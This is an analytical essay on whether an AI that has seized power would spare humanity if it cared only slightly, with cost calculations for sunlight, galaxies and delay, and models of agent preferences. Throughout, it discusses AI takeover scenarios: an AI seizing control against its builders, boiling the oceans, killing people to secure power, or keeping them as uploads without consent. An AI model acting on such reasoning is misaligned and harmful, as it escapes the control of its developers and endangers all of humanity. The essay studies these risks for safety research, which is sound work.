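# Would an agent that cares only slightly about others avoid harming them when restraint is cheap?

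## What is claimed when restraint is said to be cheap?

The argument from cheap restraint is about how very powerful agents treat those who cannot resist them. The agent may be a person, a state, a future civilisation or an AI system. The weak party is anyone the agent can harm who can neither defend themselves nor offer much in return, such as farm animals now, a small tribe inside a large country, or perhaps one day all of humanity. According to the argument, the weak party is safe even if the agent cares about it only slightly, because the powerful can often leave the weak alone and hardly notice the loss.

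Most of the debate took place among researchers who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their builders' intentions. Such systems might build so much industry that Earth becomes unlivable, or surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the planet dark. Sparing humanity might still mean giving up less than a billionth of what they stood to gain. Some of these researchers infer that even slight goodwill in the AI could keep people alive. Others reply that the AI will have no such goodwill, or will have a kind that protects nobody.

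### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent has some concern for the weak party.
2. Restraint would cost the agent a tiny share of its resources.
3. A concern of that size is enough to make the agent pay that cost.
4. Nothing else pushes the agent towards the harm.

So the agent holds back.

Concern here means a preference that others not be harmed. It is slight when it is real but weighs far less than the agent's main aims. A shopper who buys free-range eggs when they cost ten cents more, but not when they cost two dollars more, has a slight concern for hens. An interest in the weak party is not always concern in this sense, since a butterfly collector is fond of butterflies but still kills them for display.

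Restraint means refraining from an act that would harm others, as distinct from helping them. A driver shows restraint by braking for a stranger, whereas paying for the stranger's operation would be help. The cost share is the resources the agent gives up through restraint, divided by all the resources it has or will have. Including future resources matters a great deal in the AI case. If a system occupies one planet and expects to reach many galaxies, a month's delay may take a large share of this year's output but almost none of the eventual total.

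A small case shows how the premises fit together. A property developer worth $50 million is about to level a bank where a hedgehog nests. Moving the work a few metres would cost her $50, a cost share of one in a million. Let *c* be that cost, *k* the most she would pay to keep the animal from harm, and *b* the worth to her of anything else she would get out of harming it. She holds back when

*k* > *c* + *b*.

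If she would pay up to $200 for the hedgehog's sake and gains nothing else by crushing it, she moves the digger. Dividing every term by her fortune turns *c* into the cost share and leaves the comparison as it was. A tiny cost share lowers the bar, but some concern still has to clear it, and if *k* is zero no positive price is low enough. (Whether *k* grows as the agent gets richer is a separate matter, and an important one.)

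The term *b* depends on the kind of harm. Side-effect harm follows from something else the agent does and is neither wanted nor useful to it, as when the developer's digger crushes the nest on its way across the site. Instrumental harm helps the agent reach another aim, as when a gardener poisons moles to keep his lawn flat. Intended harm is harm the agent wants for its own sake, as when a boy throws stones at a cat because he enjoys its fright. In the first case *b* is zero, so a weak preference against the harm can be enough to prevent it. In the other two *b* is positive, because the gardener would have to give up his flat lawn and the boy would have to give up the fright he enjoys.

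Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes much the same division in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which contains the fullest statement of the argument as it applies to AI. He describes three ways a takeover might kill people. They might die as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example if the AI boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for material. The AI might kill them because doing so makes it easier to seize or keep power. Or it might actively want to kill them, or to alter them so thoroughly that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could prevent many deaths of the first kind but would do little to prevent the other two.

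That relies heavily on the premise that the agent has no other reason to do harm. John Clark Levin, who disagrees with Greenblatt on several points, thinks it unlikely that explosive industrial growth would kill people as mere bystanders, because humans would fight back. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the cases in which slight concern has the best chance of deciding the outcome are rarer than they seem, because an AI at war with humans has a reason to harm them, whereas a builder has no such reason to harm a hedgehog.

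### The argument from size

People often confuse this argument with a weaker one, that the universe is so large, and the weak occupy so little of it, that nobody will bother them. Both arguments assume that the powerful would give up little by leaving the weak alone, but the weaker one doesn't assume that the powerful care about them even slightly. This weaker argument is popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, wrote a much-quoted reply to it.

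In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that wants to enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that captures a star's whole output. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for daylight to reach Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the Sun's energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Arnault does not send you that sum, and the fact that he would never miss it gives him no reason to. Yudkowsky argues that the smallness of Earth likewise gives a superintelligence no reason to leave the gap.

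The argument from size would succeed for an agent that wanted only a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky expects AI companies to build agents that want more. He says that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with many different wants will have a use for all the sunlight there is if more energy can always serve even one of those wants a little better.

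Readers objected that Arnault is a poor example of a miser. One commenter put his charitable giving at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Someone who expected such a rich man to give a little to the less fortunate would have predicted his behaviour correctly. The usual answer is that Arnault chooses which causes he gives to, and you are not one of them. Yudkowsky makes this argument with arithmetic: if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and far more things than that could be bought for $77.

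I think two other differences between the cases matter more than the facts about Arnault's philanthropy. First, billions of people could ask Arnault for money, and giving $77 to every living person would take over $600 billion, more than three times what he has. Humanity is asking for one planet, though one commenter imagined a superintelligence replying that every earlier generation of AI would want a planet too. Second, the person who writes to Arnault is asking for a gift, while humanity is asking for restraint, because it wants to keep sunlight that Earth already has. Many people who would ignore a letter asking for $77 would not steal $77 from the person who wrote it.

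None of this weakens Yudkowsky's intended reply. In a follow-up to the same essay, he says that he was refuting one step, the inference from "the Solar System is large" to "an AI that is not on our side will leave us alone". Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that if somebody did manage to build an AI that wanted people to live, the Solar System would not need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

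This last point is right about an agent that cares a lot about others, which would avoid harming them even if that meant giving up a noticeable share of its resources. But it overlooks the agent that cares only slightly. If that agent has abundant resources elsewhere, restraint might take a small enough share of them for even a weak preference to be sufficient. Abundance makes no difference when concern is absent and is hardly needed when concern is strong, so the argument from slight concern applies to agents between these extremes.

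Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page headed *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They replace the billionaire with humbler examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would cost you next to nothing, but you almost certainly don't do it. Enough sugar to give the nearest anthill more food than it needs would also cost very little, but hardly anybody provides it. Many expenses are negligible, and an agent needs a reason to take on any particular one.

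The stones are a better example than the ants, because nobody has any feelings about them. Feeding an anthill is help, and the matching case of restraint would be a walker who notices the hill and steps around it, which some people do. But help and restraint are harder to separate for Earth than for an anthill, because sparing Earth would take work that somebody has to want done. Collectors that circle between Earth and the Sun must move faster than Earth does, so keeping a gap lined up with the planet would take deliberate engineering. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from us.

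On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI "would still need to care at least a little", and they think it probably will not care at all. The examples of the stones and the anthill illustrate what follows if they are right, but do not support that view. The supplement addresses the argument from slight concern on a different page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, and gives different reasons there.

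### Who disagrees, and about what

The two arguments were already distinct in 2023, when Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explained why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them. It could harvest the Sun and the biosphere, and it would have reason to remove a species capable of building a rival superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain from using them elsewhere. He called this "really the crux of the issue" and complained that Soares had not addressed it. Christiano still gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions, mostly through conflict or AI preferences against human survival. Carl Shulman, who agreed with him almost entirely, had made a related point about sharing resources in *Sharing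 the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2020). The paper considers minds that run on computers and might get far more well-being out of each unit of resources than humans can. If such minds received 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible by the standard of total well-being, and ordinary humans, in a vastly richer world, might find it more than 90% as good as having it all. The paper proposes this as a fair compromise and does not predict that anyone will adopt it. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz applied the reasoning to future civilisations, and asked whether descendants with even a weak regard for others would avoid causing suffering when that required little sacrifice.

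The premise that restraint would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources is the least disputed of the four. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and Greenblatt's estimate of the share needed to keep people alive is lower still. There is more disagreement over whether slight concern is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI will not spare the 800 gigawatts unless it cares about the result more than about anything else it could do with them, which requires more than caring a little. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that slight concern would fail to prevent mass deaths from industrial expansion, for example because the AI is impatient or racing other AIs.

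The most disputed premise is that the agent cares at all about the weak party. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, but he includes motives that other powerful beings might supply through trade, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. A commenter on the notes who followed the same reasoning would go no higher than 10 to 15%, and gave only 1% to an AI picking up the concern in training. None of these estimates is based on an experiment.

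Soares's position is more qualified than the examples of the stones and the anthill suggest. In the 2023 exchange he told Christiano that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expects such an AI to create an optimised copy of humanity, with the actual people gone. He also holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good aims. Much of the disagreement over whether the agent cares is therefore about what it would care for.

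## How small a share of resources would restraint cost?

An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors but left Earth its daylight would give up a share of the Sun's output that is easy to calculate. Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it has travelled as far as Earth, it covers a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, and Earth catches whatever falls on a disc as wide as the planet. With Earth's radius *r* at about 6.4 million metres and its distance *d* at about 150 billion metres, the share is

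π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion, the fraction that Yudkowsky applied to Arnault's fortune in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares give it as one part in 2.2 billion, which is right, and also as 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high.

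Keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, gives the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach Earth. Human bodies therefore need about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, or roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

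That is a minimum, because it covers only the energy people get from food. Crops turn very little of the light that falls on them into food, and people also want heat, transport and hospitals. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts the power that humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts, fifteen times what human bodies use. But an AI that supplied all of it would give up only 3 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

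The shares shrink further if the agent expands to other stars. Ord estimates that the Milky Way's starlight totals 4 × 10³⁷ watts, and that the starlight of all the galaxies a civilisation setting out today could ever reach totals 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

| What the agent leaves to people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the Milky Way's starlight | Share of all reachable starlight |
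|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Humanity's present power use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| All the sunlight that falls on Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | all of it | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

An agent with all those galaxies could hand over the entire Solar System and lose one part in 10²⁰ of its starlight. People who debate AI takeover usually quote a far larger share, between a trillionth and a billionth, and the difference comes from time.

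### The cost of delay

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything sent after them, including light. Ord gives the name "affectable universe" to the region that a signal leaving Earth now could still get to. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and holds about 20 billion galaxies. Every year the radius shrinks by about one light year, on a scale that leaves out the stretching of space itself. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is about three times the share lost from the radius:

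3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. He finds that the share lost is much the same for any spacecraft speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. Craft that travel at half the speed of light get half as far as light does whenever they leave, so a delay shrinks the region they can reach by the same proportion. A million years' delay would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and a billion years' delay about 20%.

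Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that this would reduce the resources AIs eventually have by well under a billionth. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people.

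The cosmology supports both figures. A month's delay loses about one part in 65 billion of the resources, which is inside Christiano's range and far below Greenblatt's limit. A year's delay loses about one part in 5 billion. An agent would lose a trillionth by waiting two days, and would have to wait more than five years to lose a billionth.

The length of the delay is much less certain than the share of resources lost for each year of it. Greenblatt and Christiano both guessed at the length, and Christiano said that it depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities and industry grow. He thought that if they grew as suddenly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, sparing people would cause a delay of hours or days.

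Waiting also lets stars burn with nobody using the light. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so a year's idleness wastes about one part in five billion of the sunlight still to come, nearly the same fraction as the loss of galaxies. This waste may hardly matter to an advanced agent with better methods than solar panels. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release 5.7% of it as light.

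Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every year of delay in settling the universe is an extremely large loss, because so many people could have been living happy lives there. He still concludes that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, since what matters most is that the settlement happens at all. Ord calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what civilisation does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

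By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would spend a year on a minute improvement to its probes. The month it might spend on sparing people is no longer than many delays it would accept for engineering reasons. But this reasoning can count against sparing people. If leaving them alive added a one in 5 billion chance that they would wreck the whole project, the AI would expect to lose as many galaxies from that risk as from a year's delay.

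This assumes that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Measurements so far are consistent with that, but Ord says they cannot yet rule out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies would no longer become permanently unreachable, and an agent would lose much less by delaying. If dark energy grew denser, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and every agent would have less time.

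An AI could lose more by waiting if other civilisations were also expanding. Suppose they were spreading at close to the speed of light and would eventually confine the AI to a region a billion light years in radius. Each year of delay would move the eventual border inwards by about half a light year, and the AI would lose about 1.5 billionths of its territory. That is more than Greenblatt's billionth, though the loss from a month's delay would be less.

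### Starting on Earth

Leaving Earth its sunlight would account for very little of the delay. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way to build a swarm of solar collectors out of Mercury. Automated machinery starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and throws material into space, where factories turn it into more collectors. These beam power back, which speeds up the digging. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors, but the digging accelerates enough to dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

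The finished swarm could launch probes towards every galaxy within range. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part of each probe that arrives and copies itself weighs 30 grams. Their most energy-intensive design uses fusion rockets to slow the probes at their destination, and all its launches together would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth its usual sunlight would make the launches take about ten microseconds longer.

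An agent that started on Mercury could leave Earth alone and lose almost nothing. But an AI would start on Earth, where its first data centres and factories would be. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. Refusing to do this would delay its expansion into space, so it would reach fewer galaxies.

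Heat is probably the tightest limit on an AI that wants people to keep living outdoors. Earth receives about 14,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, so after about fourteen doublings of energy use, industry on Earth would give off as much heat as the Sun delivers. After seven doublings, it would give off around 1% as much. Somewhere in that range, an AI that meant to keep the climate livable would have to stop expanding on Earth and expand in space instead. Christiano considered this sort of damage more important and more plausible than a darkened Sun.

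A simple model of growth shows how much time the AI might lose. Suppose its industry doubles every *T* months, and restraint leaves it with only a fraction *s* of the capacity it could otherwise have had early on. It will reach any later size behind schedule by

*T* × log₂(1/*s*).

If industry doubles every month and the AI gives up 90% of its early capacity, it falls 3.3 months behind and loses about 0.05 billionths of the reachable galaxies. If industry doubles every year, the AI falls 3.3 years behind and loses about 0.6 billionths. The model also explains why Christiano expected a shorter delay if AI developed very suddenly, since the AI can make up for a poor start sooner when industry doubles faster.

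The model leaves out the possibility that some step in building space industry can only happen on Earth. If space industry depended for years on one mineral or one kind of factory, and the AI could not produce more of it without poisoning the air, the growth rate would fall and the delay could be much longer than a few doubling times. Nobody in the debate has worked out in detail how an AI would move its industry off the planet while keeping the planet livable.

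### An intact Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth as it is. Greenblatt ranks three levels of restraint by the share of the AI's eventual resources each would take. Leaving Earth free of catastrophic environmental damage would take the most, though he still expects it to take less than a billionth. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less, because the AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them. Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads would take the least, which he puts at about a trillionth or possibly less.

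Leaving Earth intact would be a large sacrifice for the AI because it would rule out using the oceans and most of the crust, as well as any industry on the ground that gives off too much heat. Housing people in shelters would remove most of those limits once the shelters were ready. But the shelters would need air, food and cooling for eight billion people before the outside became unlivable, so the AI would have to build them when it had the fewest factories. If it waited until it had plenty of factories, it would have to delay the industrial growth that makes the shelters necessary.

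Uploads take up very little room. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one human brain, and calculate that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could in theory store 5 × 10²² bits in a gram. At that density, a record of every living person would weigh about 130 grams. The same record in DNA would weigh about 11 kilograms, at a density that experimenters have already achieved with small amounts of data. Running the minds would also take power, but the AI could wait to run them until it had plenty.

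The scanning might be harder. A trillionth of the reachable galaxies corresponds to a two-day delay, so to stay within Greenblatt's figure, the AI would have to scan eight billion brains without delaying its expansion by more than two days. Such a machine may be possible, but the small size of the records is not evidence that it is. Also, not everyone would regard the result as survival. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death, unless the person would accept it on reflection.

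The thousandfold gap between the top and bottom of the ranking matters for an agent with only slight concern. Suppose an AI would give up at most one part in 100 billion of its resources to keep people alive, which allows it a delay of 20 days. Uploads would easily fit within that limit if Greenblatt is right about the resources they require. The AI might also provide shelters, but it would probably not leave Earth intact if that meant a month's delay.

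### Reasons to expect a higher cost

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion covers only the light that the AI's collectors would miss, and leaves out the work of managing waste heat. A swarm that absorbs the Sun's output has to shed nearly all of that energy, mostly as infrared radiation. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. Earth would still be getting its sunlight too, so the total would be about twice the usual amount, and the AI would have to keep directing the waste heat elsewhere for as long as people lived there. No published estimate quantifies that work, though it could be large in absolute terms and still be a small part of a project that involves dismantling a planet.

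The AI would also need to watch people, since they might sabotage it or build a rival. Shulman replied that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with what people need to live. Ten guards per person, each using as much power as a human body, would take 8 trillion watts, or 2 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output. The remaining risk is harder to estimate. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss of a billionth of everything. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce this risk to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems plausible for an AI with robots everywhere, but much less so for one that has only just seized power.

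For an agent that could never leave the Solar System, Earth would be far more valuable for its matter than for the sunlight it receives. Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and about one part in 450 of the mass of all the planets. Its share drops to about three millionths if the agent can lift material out of the Sun, as some proposals for advanced civilisations suggest. The solar collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's design need only half the mass of Mercury, a small planet. Sparing Earth would noticeably reduce the agent's resources only if it had a use for nearly all the rock in the Solar System.

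A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the fraction but objected to calling it small. If sparing Earth now means losing one galaxy later, and that galaxy is a billionth of the total, the AI still gives up a hundred billion stars. Ord counts 20 billion galaxies, and a billionth of those is twenty. The loss would be smaller with slower ships. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only about 116 million galaxies, and a billionth of those is roughly a ninth of one galaxy.

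Even a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, by Ord's figures. At a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, that is about three stars for every person now alive. Greenblatt agreed in his reply that a billionth of the total would be a very large amount to an AI, and that some kinds of caring would not lead it to give up resources on that scale. When he speaks of slight caring, he means the AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of what it has.

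## When does slight concern lead an agent to pay?

Two AIs could both slightly prefer that humanity survive, other things being equal, yet one might kill everyone for a single extra galaxy while the other would give up ten galaxies to avoid it. They differ in how this concern enters their preferences, which we can work out with a small model.

Let *R* be all the resources the agent would have if it ignored the weak party, and *c* what it gives up by sparing them. Let *V*(*x*) be how well *x* units of resources serve its main aims. Restraint sets those aims back by *V*(*R*) − *V*(*R* − *c*). If sparing the weak party is worth *k* to the agent on the same scale, and it gains nothing else from the harm, it pays when

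*k* ≥ *V*(*R*) − *V*(*R* − *c*).

The developer and her hedgehog were a simple case of this, measured in dollars. In general, whether slight concern leads an agent to restrain itself depends on the shape of *V* and on whether *k* grows as the agent gets richer.

If an AI can reach ten billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing humanity, then *R* is 10¹⁰, *c* is 1, and the share it loses is one in ten billion. A delay of half a year would lose about the same share.

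### Amounts and shares

Suppose first that the AI has a linear preference for galaxies, so that *V*(*x*) = *x*, and an amount-based concern for people. Its loss from restraint is *c* however large *R* is, so it restrains itself if *k* ≥ *c*. If it values humanity's survival as much as a million stars, it would delay its expansion by nearly three minutes to save humanity. But restraint means giving up a galaxy of about a hundred billion stars, which is 100,000 times more than the AI is willing to give up. It therefore refuses, even though it owns billions of other galaxies.

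A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected most AIs to prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans feature so heavily in their training data. But the choice AIs will actually face is between people and one more solar system's worth of computing material. The commenter allowed each person a hundred times their body weight in matter to live comfortably, and estimated that this much matter could carry out about 10³⁹ operations a second. All the computers now in existence would need about three billion years to do what that matter could do in one second.

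Such an agent can even stop sparing the weak party because its own prospects improve. A delay loses a roughly fixed share of the reachable galaxies, so *c* rises roughly in proportion to *R*. Suppose restraint always loses one ten-billionth of what an AI can reach, and the AI values people at a million stars. It will spare them as long as it expects to reach fewer than 100,000 galaxies. If it learns that it can reach more, it will stop sparing them, although it cares about them as much as before.

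Share-based concern removes this problem. An agent with weight *w* will give up a fraction *w* of whatever it has, so *k* equals *wR* and the condition becomes

*w* ≥ *c*/*R*.

An AI that gives others a weight of one in a billion would give up as many as ten galaxies for humanity. Restraint requires giving up only one, so the AI would spare humanity. With a weight of one in a hundred billion, it would give up at most a tenth of a galaxy, so it would not hold back and humanity would die.

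In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano proposed a measure of this kind, gauging an agent's kindness by the share of its wealth that it would spend on giving the weak what they want. He thought humans collectively would devote far more than a millionth of their wealth to this, which in the example would be more than 10,000 galaxies. He also described the quantity as how heavily kindness weighs against the agent's other preferences and, if the agent resembles an economy of smaller agents, as the fraction of them that are kind. These descriptions agree for some agents but not for others. A linear agent that gives people 1% of the weight it gives to its favourite project may give them nothing, because by its own standards every galaxy does more good in the project.

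One reason an agent might have share-based concern is that resources matter less to it the more of them it has. Let *V*(*x*) = ln *x*, the natural logarithm. Going from one galaxy to two is then worth as much to the AI as going from five billion to ten billion. The loss from restraint is

ln *R* − ln(*R* − *c*) = −ln(1 − *c*/*R*) ≈ *c*/*R*,

so an AI that puts a fixed value *w* on sparing people pays under almost exactly the same condition as before. In the example the approximation is off by one part in 20 billion.

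An agent with logarithmic preferences loses little utility when it gives up a small share of its resources, but a great deal when it loses nearly all of them. Suppose leaving people alive added a one in ten billion chance that they would strike back and reduce the AI from ten billion galaxies to one. A linear agent would treat that risk as equivalent to losing one galaxy. For the logarithmic agent, the fall would lower utility by ln(10¹⁰), or about 23, so a one in ten billion chance of it lowers expected utility by 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. That is more than twice the loss that an AI with a weight of one in a billion on others will accept to spare them.

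Share-based concern doesn't require diminishing returns, though. An AI might value every galaxy equally and also regard its whole project as worth a billionth more if nobody was killed to make room for it. Its total is then *x* without people and *x*(1 + *w*) with them, and it spares people if *w* is at least *c*/(*R* − *c*), which is again nearly *c*/*R*. Sparing people is worth more to it the larger the project is, much as someone might think a killing spoils a great achievement more than a small one.

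### Other kinds of agent

An AI needs far less concern still if its main aim stops benefiting from more resources past some point. If that aim can use only a thousand galaxies and the AI has ten billion, giving one up does no damage to the aim, so any positive concern for others is enough to make the AI do it.

In practice the value of more resources would probably tail off gradually. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, works with the formula

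*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻ᵅˣ,

which rises fast at first and then creeps towards 1 without getting there. Suppose the first billion galaxies bring the AI halfway to complete satisfaction. Every further billion halves what is still missing, so ten billion galaxies leave a shortfall of one part in 1,024, and the last galaxy contributes about 7 parts in 10¹³. A concern worth that much is sufficient, and it is about 150 times smaller than the least share-based concern that would save humanity. If a hundred million galaxies brought the AI halfway, the last galaxy would contribute about 5 parts in 10³⁹.

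An agent that has everything it wants can still lose it, so extra resources are useful as insurance. If sparing people raises by *p* the chance that the agent's main aim fails completely, it has to value sparing them more than *p* times as much as fully achieving that aim, so any positive concern is enough only when *p* is zero.

Some agents may value each further unit more than the last, and these are the most dangerous to be at the mercy of. In a fictional example from *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, such an agent has taken the whole world except for one townhouse, whose occupant holds a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The house takes up about half a trillionth of the world and would add 300 terabytes to the agent's memory of 900 thousand billion terabytes. But the agent's reward grows exponentially with memory, so it would accept almost certain destruction for a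 slim chance of getting the house. In the galaxy example, an AI whose satisfaction doubled with each new galaxy would lose half its satisfaction by giving up one galaxy. It would spare humanity only if doing so was worth as much to it as all the galaxies it had left.

Some agents have no single scale of value. A state, a company or a mind with many drives may act on a compromise among parts that want different things. Suppose one part wants only that humanity be spared, the rest want only galaxies, and the kind part holds a share *s* of the whole. If each part controls its own share, the kind part has *sR* galaxies and can spare humanity if *s* ≥ *c*/*R*. If a majority decides every question, the other parts outvote the kind part however little it asks for.

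Bargaining gives a result close to separate ownership. In a standard model from economics, the weighted Nash bargaining solution, the parts would agree on the probability *q* of sparing humanity that makes

*q*ˢ × (*R* − *cq*)¹⁻ˢ

as large as possible, assuming that they all get nothing if they fail to agree. The solution is *q* = *sR*/*c*, or certainty when that comes to more than 1. A stake of one in a billion therefore makes humanity safe, and a stake of one in a hundred billion gives it a one in ten chance.

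Finally, an agent may follow a fixed rule against harming. It then rules out harmful acts and does as well as it can with the remaining options, so its decision not to harm doesn't depend on *R* or *c*. Greenblatt argues that people often have motives like this, which concern how they act as well as how the universe ends up. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. A rule can still be weak, lapsing when obeying it would mean giving up more than some limit. The agent then behaves as if its concern were amount-based if the limit is a fixed amount, or share-based if the limit is a fraction of its wealth.

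| Kind of agent | It pays if | Least concern that saves humanity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear preference, amount-based concern | *k* ≥ *c* | Humanity is worth a whole galaxy |
| Share-based concern | *w* ≥ *c*/*R* | One part in ten billion |
| Logarithmic value of resources | *w* ≥ about *c*/*R* | One part in ten billion |
| Saturating main aim, no added risk | *k* > 0 | Anything above zero |
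| Value doubles with each galaxy | *k* ≥ half of *V*(*R*) | Humanity is worth half of all the AI could have |
| Bargaining parts, one of them kind | *s* ≥ *c*/*R* | A stake of one part in ten billion |
| Fixed rule against harming | The rule covers the act | The AI does no weighing |

An AI may have to make two sacrifices to avoid killing people, first to seize power without bloodshed and then to spare people as its industry grows. Levin argues that it would kill people as bystanders only if it had a "Goldilocks" level of concern, strong enough to choose a bloodless takeover, which probably requires the larger sacrifice, but too weak to mind killing billions afterwards. Under the model, this combination looks even less likely than he suggests. An AI that gives up a thousandth of its prospects to avoid killing people during the takeover is very unlikely to refuse to give up a ten-billionth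 later. If the weight it gives to others stays the same, the smaller, later sacrifice decides whether people survive only if killing them during the takeover would have barely helped the AI win. Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance that an AI would care enough to give up more than a thousandth.

### Peaches and apples

One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that it is a fallacy to infer from an agent's "slight caring" that it would devote a small percentage of its resources to what it cares about. For example, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and has no particular wish for variety, buys peaches every time rather than giving apples 1% of the fruit budget or the pantry. Even a shopper with a modest taste for variety might not buy apples if they are only the tenth favourite fruit, because the top five may provide enough variety.

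Greenblatt had estimated a roughly 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough. The commenter thought that failure was the default, and that a small motive would have an effect only under further conditions, such as a strong drive for variety or returns that diminish steeply enough to outweigh a hundred billion suns.

The commenter also offered a toy model in which an AI chooses what to put in place of each galaxy, and one option is a preserved Earth. The AI chooses with some randomness but is more likely to pick options it values more. If it makes one quick choice, it sometimes picks an option it values only weakly. But if it has to carry out a plan of many steps, it can switch to something it likes better at each step. Suppose it has a 1% chance of choosing the preserved Earth at any step. With one step per galaxy, it would preserve about a hundred million Earths across ten billion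 galaxies. With ten separate steps per galaxy, the chance for each galaxy drops to one in 10²⁰, and it would almost certainly preserve none. An AI's answer to a quick question about its preferences could therefore be a poor guide to what it does with a galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a love of variety. What he means by slight caring already includes giving up a billionth or a trillionth of one's wealth, and he would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He distinguished being willing to give up a billionth of your wealth, even after discovering that you are extremely rich, from being willing to trade a fixed amount of value, which becomes a smaller fraction of your wealth as it grows.

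This answers the charge of fallacy. If an AI that cares slightly is one willing to give up a billionth of its wealth, then by definition it will give up a ten-billionth. The dispute is now over whether the AI cares in this sense, which is harder to establish than it seemed. Someone defending that premise has to show that the amount the AI would give up for people grows in proportion to its wealth, and not just that it would rather have people around than not.

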